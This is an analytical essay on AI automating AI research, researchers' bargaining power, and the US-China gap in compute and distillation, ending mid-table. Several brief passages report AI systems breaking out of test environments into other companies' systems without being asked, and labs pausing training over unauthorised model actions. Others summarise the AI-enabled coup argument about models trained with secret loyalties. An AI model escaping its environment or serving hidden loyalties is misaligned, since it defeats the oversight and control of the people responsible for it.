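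In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Aaronson considers this way of using AI standard now.

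These are original ideas about problems that many capable people had worked on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought earlier in the year that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. The proofs make that view harder to defend, at least for mathematics. But Clark also suggested in *Automating AI Research* that mathematics and computer science may be unusually suited to AI, so success there may not carry over to other fields.

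A major theoretical idea may also save a laboratory no compute. The 3SUM result lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which for a list of a billion numbers reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, even if each step takes no longer than before. The result matters because it shows that a supposed barrier does not exist, whereas a useful training method must make models better for the same compute.

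### Why a proof is easier to find than a training method

One likely explanation is the cost of checking. A mathematician, or sometimes a computer, can check a proof without training a model. A new training method needs experiments, and their results vary from run to run and may not hold at larger scale. If each attempt costs g to generate and v to check, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, then the average cost of a success is

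(g + v)/p.

Suppose an idea costs $10 to generate and one in a thousand works. If checking each idea costs $1, a success costs $11,000, so even a system with poor judgement can afford to try every idea. If checking needs a $5,000 training run, a success costs about $5 million. A researcher who picks ideas well enough that one in a hundred works saves $9,900 per success in the first case and about $4.5 million in the second.

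Good judgement about experiments is therefore very valuable when compute is scarce. In this example, a tenfold better success rate helps a laboratory as much as ten times the compute for experiments. Only a laboratory with many chips can partly make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas.

Low success rates have been good enough in mathematics. Clark describes an earlier project in which mathematicians had a Gemini model attempt about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The project yielded 13 solutions, one of which the mathematicians considered interesting.

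AI also does much better at AI research when the goal is clear and the agents can measure their progress cheaply. In a project Anthropic describes, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as supervisor. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Checking an idea at that size would have cost much more.

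Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, however. In August 2026, before the two new algorithms appeared, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared the pace of public discoveries in several fields. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. In the widely used security software OpenSSL, for example, they rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had accelerated somewhat. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train a small language model to a given standard. Yet a computer can check most of these efficiency results, and people have used AI to work on some of them.

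METR offers several possible reasons. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, some problems may suit AI better, and laboratories may keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic deliberately limits how much its public model Fable 5 can help with building frontier language models. This may have weakened Fable 5's performance in Epoch AI's test, and it means a laboratory can have a better AI researcher than the one it sells to its rivals.

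Another difference is that mathematicians had already stated the famous problems precisely and agreed that they mattered. METR notes that many AI discoveries started from generic prompts, but that experts can still contribute by choosing the problem and checking the answer. In AI research, deciding what to ask is often a large part of the work.

### What people at Anthropic still decide

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic's coding agent came out in February 2025. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code.

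The share of code that AI writes, like the number of lines, overstates how much AI contributes. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's share of its research and development directly. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude rated each category on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously.

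Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that when AI leads, it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction to take the research. A model may rate AI work too highly, and Anthropic hasn't published the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check which decisions Anthropic means.

People still have an advantage in what Anthropic calls research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at much the same things. Anthropic has some evidence that this gap is narrowing. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would do next. A Claude judge that knew how the session turned out preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025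 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best April 2026 model, the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

The large amount of AI work also takes people's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August employees' interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, so employees built tools to monitor the agents. Managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement when hiring, and a smaller share of new technical jobs went to junior staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports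 that reviewing code had also become a constraint.

Anthropic argues that research can accelerate greatly even if AI never acquires good research taste. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is good at that. Anthropic quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. How much a laboratory gains from automating this work depends on how much the need for new ideas still holds it back.

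### How far a small human share can hold research back

Tadepalli's model gives a way to work this out. Let a be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and X the amount of AI labour as a multiple of the human staff. People spend all their time on the tasks that only they can do. Compared with what the staff would manage alone, research is then

R = [a^(1/σ) × X^(−(1−σ)/σ) + (1 − a)^(1/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ)),

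where σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The formula holds as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that people have no reason to help with the automated tasks. The table uses Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour, relative to staff | Research, relative to staff alone | Gain from 1% more people | Gain from 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
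| 90% | 100 times | 68 times | 0.34% | 0.66% |
| 90% | 10,000 times | 315 times | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 90% | Unlimited | 370 times | 1.00% | None |
| 99% | 100 times | 101 times | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 7,800 times | 0.16% | 0.84% |
| 99% | Unlimited | 134,000 times | 1.00% | None |

People become the binding input once AI labour reaches about 280 times human labour if 90% of tasks are automated, or about 130,000 times if 99% are. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which would be 10,000 times a staff of 2,000. If the company used all of that capacity for research, the binding input would be people at 90% automation and AI labour, which depends on chips, at 99%. Both conclusions would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high or too low.

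The ceilings depend more on σ. If research tasks can't replace one another at all, σ is 0 and the ceilings are only 10 times the staff's own output at 90% automation and 100 times at 99%. With 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour, people would then be the bottleneck at both levels of automation. Tadepalli considers values of σ from 0 to 0.83. He takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of how AI automates the economy, so it is not a measurement of AI research.

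The model treats each task as either automated or not, so Anthropic's figures don't show where the company stands today. If only the 26% of work that Claude leads counts as automated, and people do the rest without help, research can't exceed 2.2 times what the staff would manage alone. If automated work includes everything Claude at least collaborates on, which is more than 90%, the limit is at least 370 times. The lower limit is closer to METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though that finding includes the effects of more compute.

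Tadepalli's own estimates suggest the human share could shrink quickly. He assumes AI can do every task that would take a skilled person less than a certain time, and uses METR's finding that this time has recently doubled about every 131 days. Each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, a laboratory would go from 90% to 99% automation in about 11 months. In 80% of his simulations of a software intelligence explosion, the cost of AI labour is a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do.

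But the length of a task is a poor guide to how much judgement it needs. An experienced researcher may need only minutes to see that a research direction has failed, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept going for days. If AI learns to do longer tasks but still chooses badly between directions, people could still have to make those choices long after AI can write all the code. More AI labour would then make the people who choose well more valuable. At 90% automation, the gain from 1% more human labour is 0.34% when AI labour is 100 times the human staff, and 0.91% when it is 10,000 times.

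## The bargaining power of scarce researchers, from the OpenAI revolt to the resignations of 2026

Researchers can make demands as long as their company can't replace them. They can ask for more money, refuse to work on a project, or threaten to leave if the company's leaders behave badly. If AI takes over all of their work, they lose this power, and the leaders have fewer people to keep on their side. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed how strong this power can be when nearly all of them turned against the board.

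### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that all the directors resign and that Altman get his job back. Within days Altman returned, and two of the three directors who had refused to resign left the board.

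The threat was credible because the employees could move to Microsoft. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reports that, according to the letter, Microsoft had offered all of them jobs in a new research unit led by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. Microsoft also had plenty of chips, so they could have continued their research there, while the board would have kept a company with almost no staff. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. OpenAI's investors were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. It is therefore hard to say how much the staff would have achieved alone.

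The episode is an awkward example of staff holding a leader in check, because they used their power to restore Altman after the board responsible for overseeing him had removed him. If AI systems had been able to run OpenAI's research, the board could probably have ignored the staff's letter. When staff lose their leverage, whoever formally controls the company gains power, and that may be the chief executive or the people trying to remove one.

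### What companies pay for researchers

If talent were becoming plentiful, its price should fall. In July 2025, while Meta was building a new superintelligence laboratory, it reportedly offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports that an Anthropic co-founder confirmed the offers and called them quite cheap compared with the value the company creates. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, mentions reported packages of up to $300 million over four years. That would be $75 million a year, about 50 times the $1.5 million in stock that an average OpenAI employee receives annually. He warns that some of these numbers are inflated.

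Pay and hiring have not fallen since. In November 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) put Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per employee per month. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's stock market listing made hundreds of people millionaires, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down. Google lost two of its best-known scientists within three days in June. One of them, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic CEO急了* (新智元, 2026), OpenAI reportedly hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, in July to lead its research on AI that improves itself. The project of automating AI research apparently still needed a particular person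 to run it.

High pay doesn't always keep researchers. Over one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites, while Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%.

In China, pay has risen for ordinary researchers and interns as well as for stars. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that a handful of people at each company earn 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year or more. An ordinary researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan, twice as much as a year earlier. Doctoral interns in the most important areas get 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years ago an average doctoral intern got 10,000 yuan a month. This comparison exaggerates the rise in intern pay, because it sets the most sought-after interns against the average one. Still, the figures don't suggest that companies have stopped wanting beginners, while at Anthropic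 juniors have been getting a smaller share of new technical jobs.

However, high pay is an imperfect measure of scarcity. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that such pay can last only while the buyers have cash. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, so even a very large salary is a small expense for them. Companies also pay for what researchers know about a rival's methods, including which experiments failed, though some candidates reveal this in job interviews. An automated researcher with excellent ideas would not immediately make this knowledge worthless.

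High pay for researchers is compatible with compute being the binding input, and scarce compute can even be the reason for it. According to 智能涌现, a single full-scale experiment in China can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. A researcher whose judgement prevents one wasted run of 50 million yuan saves the company a year's pay for 25 researchers earning 2 million yuan each.

### Why pay can rise before it falls

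Partial automation should make some researchers more valuable, because AI does everything around their work faster and leaves the whole project waiting for them. Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With a again as the share of tasks AI can do, and R as research relative to the staff alone, one more researcher adds

[(1 − a) × R]^(1/σ)

times as much research as one more researcher did before AI. The table again takes σ as 0.61. If there is too little AI labour to cover the automated tasks, people help with them too, and the value of an extra person stays at 1.

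| Tasks AI can do | Value of one more researcher if AI labour is 100 times the staff | Value if AI labour is 10,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 23 | 290 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,300 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 43 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Pay would not rise a thousandfold, because extra research is worth less to a company that already has a lot of it. An extra researcher would still become much more valuable at first, but near full automation would be no more useful than one more AI worker. The company would then have no reason to pay a person more than the AI worker costs to run. If tokens cost $10 per million, for example, the half a million tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for a day's research would cost $5.

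Only people who can do the remaining tasks benefit from the rise. Someone who mostly writes routine code competes with AI from the start, so automation could widen the pay gap between researchers before it lowers pay for all of them. The high pay of 2026 is also weak evidence of how soon full automation will come. If AI labour is 10,000 times that of the human staff, researchers are worth more at 99% automation than at 90%, and their pay might collapse with hardly any warning.

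### What a walkout would cost an automated laboratory

Pay depends on the value of one more researcher, whereas a revolt threatens to remove nearly all of them at once. Imagine that OpenAI's staff had walked out when AI could do 90% of research tasks and AI labour was unlimited. Research would then be at the 370-fold ceiling in Tadepalli's model, where it is proportional to the number of people left. The 23 employees who did not sign the letter would still have done about 11 times as much research as all 770 had done without AI. (This treats every employee as a researcher and assumes that the 23 had the right skills.)

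But if the other 747 had moved to a company with equally good AI and enough chips, that company would have done research 32 times as fast as OpenAI. So a walkout can still ruin a company with close rivals. A company that is well ahead of its rivals and keeps its best model to itself could survive a walkout if a small loyal staff stayed, so employees could lose much of their leverage even without full automation.

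### The resignations of 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon, who did not call the companies' safety work fake, complained that researchers see the danger and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

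Two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, head of the alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

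David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

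Employees had also tried acting together. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, partly in response to such concerns, took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. The letter had more signatures than the 2023 letter but achieved less. One reason may be that staff in 2023 could threaten to join a competitor, a threat that is of little use to people who want every competitor to slow down.

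In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers to consider moving instead to groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio acknowledges that staff at frontier companies have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough.

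### What leaving can still change

Resignations slow research less as AI does more of the work. In Tadepalli's model, with AI labour equal to 100 times the staff, losing a tenth of the staff slows research by about 4% at 90% automation and by about 0.1% at 99%. If the people most worried about safety leave, the company may also lose those most likely to object to a dangerous decision. While people still make the important choices, each of them directs a growing amount of AI labour, so anyone who leaves gives up more influence than before.

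That argument for staying is good only if the people who stay use their influence. In a *TIME* interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon said that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were simply trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

People who leave can also help outsiders find out what companies are doing. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warns that a company could go through an intelligence explosion, or lose control of its systems, without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their AI is improving, report serious incidents and near-misses, and let independent organisations check their safety measures. A former employee's expertise remains useful to outsiders even if the company no longer needs their labour, though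 their inside knowledge soon goes out of date when research moves fast.

### Leaders who no longer need human cooperation

The loss of staff power could matter far beyond the companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that military and government leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. People who seize power normally need others to carry out their orders, and those others can refuse. With an AI workforce, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

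Forethought's summary *AI-enabled coups* puts the leaders of frontier AI projects among those most likely to attempt a coup. They could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. Today, training a model with a hidden loyalty would probably require the help of several researchers, any of whom could object. If AI did the training, perhaps only a few people would know.

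The argument depends on the AI workforce obeying its leader. In 2026, models from more than one developer broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems without being asked to. A leader who replaced people with such systems would remove a human check without gaining a workforce that reliably obeys. Though not reassuring, this is a reason to doubt that a coup would succeed.

Employees could still report wrongdoing once their labour is no longer needed, as long as the company still employs people who can see what is happening. Davidson has also suggested, on the Future of Life Institute podcast, building AI workers that follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several people with power. These could replace some of the oversight that human staff now provide, but outsiders would need a way to verify that the company's leaders had not trained the AIs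 to stop doing this.

Employees may also have votes, which don't depend on how scarce their skills are. At Anthropic, however, those votes can strengthen the founders. Mowshowitz reads the company's stock market filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust meant to oversee the company.

Regulators can inspect a company, and customers can refuse to depend on it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments increase their oversight of frontier projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Chip owners could stop a company more directly by cutting off the compute that its AI workforce runs on, but they may have invested in the company and profit from its growth. Google also depends much less on other companies' compute, because it designs its own AI chips and owns large data centres.

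## Chinese laboratories: far fewer chips, a few months behind

A company can stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips. US export controls have restricted Chinese developers' access to the best chips for years, so they are a good test of whether compute already decides who leads. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but that Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

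### How far behind the best Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the shortest recent estimates of the lag. For each open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The index puts models released at different times on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier.

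This figure depends on the date used. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, when the lag was 52 days (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The scores are on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

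Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own cybersecurity tests and estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Part of a lag in cybersecurity can be deliberate. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

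The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. For Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch index, and K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model in advanced mathematics. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so three months probably understates the lag in general ability.

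### Models that only the laboratories have

These lags are measured from a US model's public release, but its developer has usually had the model for some time by then. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01. The public got a model of about the same capability, Claude Fable 5, 105 days later, on June 9. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for equally long before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 198 days, or six and a half months, behind on December 3.

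That probably overcorrects. Moonshot also has its models before the public does, so only the difference between the two delays should count. One source of difference is that US laboratories test their models' safety more thoroughly, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the gap.

The backward-looking lag also doesn't measure how long a follower will need to reach today's best model. Based on the trends in July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, but it is a forecast made before K3.1 Pro came out.

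### What three months is worth in compute

Davidson and Houlden's estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year gives a way to convert time into compute. A lag of t months is worth a factor of

10^(t/12).

| Lag | Length | Equivalent gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 times |
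| Kimi K3, on the Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 2.3 to 2.8 times |
| Best open model in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's measure | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 times |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.8 times |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 4.6 to 6.8 times |

The result is not very sensitive to the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues collected separate rates for training compute and algorithms. Multiplying these gives 12- to 15-fold growth a year, which would raise the result from 1.8 to about 2.

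The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million. The Next Web reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba. Sources identified them as H200s, though Alibaba denies this. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so OpenAI had 87 times as much compute as this cluster and Anthropic 60 times as much.

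These ratios are too high because the cluster held only some of Moonshot's chips, but people in the industry describe a gap of similar size. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, as putting the gap at a factor of 10 to 100. Epoch AI assumes a factor of ten, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If both sides had equally good software and divided their chips in the same way, a tenfold gap would put Chinese laboratories a year behind, and an 87-fold gap would put them nearly two years behind.

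They do not divide their chips in the same way, however, and this accounts for a good part of the difference. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, and the rest to serve its customers. In 2024 only about a tenth of its R&D compute went into final training runs. If that share held in 2025, those runs took the equivalent of 87,000 chips on average, which is 4.4 times the cluster that trained K3. A gap of 4.4 times is worth just under eight months. (OpenAI could also put far more than its average into one short run, so the gap between the largest runs may be wider.)

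Moonshot is therefore short of chips mostly for experiments and for serving customers. Tom's Hardware reports that the company soon ran out of capacity to run K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list. A laboratory in this position can train a model close to the frontier as long as it does not have to make every discovery behind the model itself.

More chips do not guarantee a better model either. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in July 2026 scaling01 found Google behind Chinese developers on the Intelligence Index. Google recovered in the autumn with Gemini 4. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But Raschka calculates that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's model.

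### Copied methods and efficient engineering

Epoch AI points out that a method helps a laboratory catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than its richer rivals. Published research is available to everyone, so by itself it does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute. But it does save followers the work of discovering which methods succeed. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the best-known Chinese reasoning model, took about a tenth of the training compute that it guesses o1 took.

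Laboratories that copy a method still need to run experiments, because a paper or a rumour seldom contains every detail that matters. Even MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their R&D compute on things other than final training runs. After learning a new method, a follower also has to train a model with it, which may take another three months.

Chinese developers also have ideas of their own. 佘 (2026) reports in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot attributes K3's performance mainly to an original architecture, including a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words in a text to one another. Moonshot has an obvious interest in this explanation, but training on another model's answers would not reveal how to build such an architecture, so at least this part of K3 did not come from distillation. Z.ai similarly says that a new design lets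 its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), match models about three to four times its size.

A shortage of chips may encourage this kind of work, because a laboratory with few chips gains a lot from a risky idea that saves compute, while one planning an enormous training run has more to lose if the idea fails. Epoch AI still expects the richer laboratories to innovate faster, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Most of the major advances so far, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

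### How much distillation explains

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named six, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competing models, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, describes how this works in practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to laboratories because they pay once for the answer to a difficult question and can then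 use it in training repeatedly.

The saving can be large. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. At Claude Opus 5.5's late-2026 output price of $20 per million tokens, that much text would cost $2 million, less than 2% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that the American company's chips generate the data, which leaves the Chinese developer's chips free, and that other Chinese developers can then distil from the first one.

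Informed sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a figure. China's Commerce Ministry replied, in a statement translated by CSET, that many US companies have distilled Chinese models too. If so, China's relative advantage from distillation is smaller, though the company with the weaker model has more to learn.

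Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves severalfold in compute, but the evidence is patchy. Part of it is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the methods used. Distillation also transfers some skills much better than others. A very small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 84% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. This uneven transfer could help explain why Chinese models look closer to the frontier on some benchmarks than on others.

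American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, which roughly tested how much their Chinese rivals had depended on it. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No Chinese developer released a flagship model for about three months after Kimi K3.

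佘 takes K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation, since Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place. That is fair, but distillation may still matter, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and could still have used answers it had collected earlier. According to Maier, the main change was substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, a stage of training for which Epoch AI expects distillation to be a poor substitute. K3.1 Pro is therefore the best evidence that Moonshot can do without American models' answers, but it also suggests that Moonshot needs chips.

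### Chips from abroad

Many of those chips are American. Michael Kratsios, a White House director, claimed in July that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. Buying them broke US export rules, but Tom's Hardware notes that renting them abroad was still allowed. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot wants its next model, Kimi K4, to be significantly larger and would need additional advanced Nvidia chips to train it.

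A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts such rentals. People familiar with Moonshot, speaking anonymously, told The Business Times that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Their estimate is a prediction, but losing some chips would hardly delay Moonshot if it were mainly short of researchers or ideas. Compute therefore appears to be the input that limits Moonshot, even though copying has kept its models near the frontier.

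Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot's flagship is two months behind on the day it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag rises from two months to eight before the next model appears, and averages five. With a year, it rises to 14 months and averages eight. The average gap in effective compute would grow from 2.6 times to 4.6 times. Ahmed (2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

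Chinese chips could replace some of what Moonshot would lose. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model performed as well as OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. Training a near-frontier model evidently does not require American hardware, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

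### Whether automated research would narrow the gap

OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025 was about 44 times that of the cluster that trained K3. If Moonshot had equally good researchers and only that cluster, then under the formula with σ = 1 and equal weights, OpenAI would have 6.6 times Moonshot's research input today and 44 times as much after full automation. Moonshot would then depend on copying even more than it does now.

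How well copying would work can be estimated roughly. Let T be the ratio of the leader's training compute to the follower's, s the factor by which the leader's software improves in a year, D the time in years the follower needs to copy an improvement, and d the factor by which distillation cuts the compute it needs. If the follower discovers nothing itself, the gap in effective compute is

T × s^D / d.

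The table uses the ratio of 4.4 for T. The first row is based on threefold software progress a year and guesses for the other two values. Its result happens to be close to the 1.8 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other rows show what would happen if automation raised software progress to 30-fold a year.

| Case | Time to copy | Saving from distillation | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today | 3 months | 3 times | 1.9 times |
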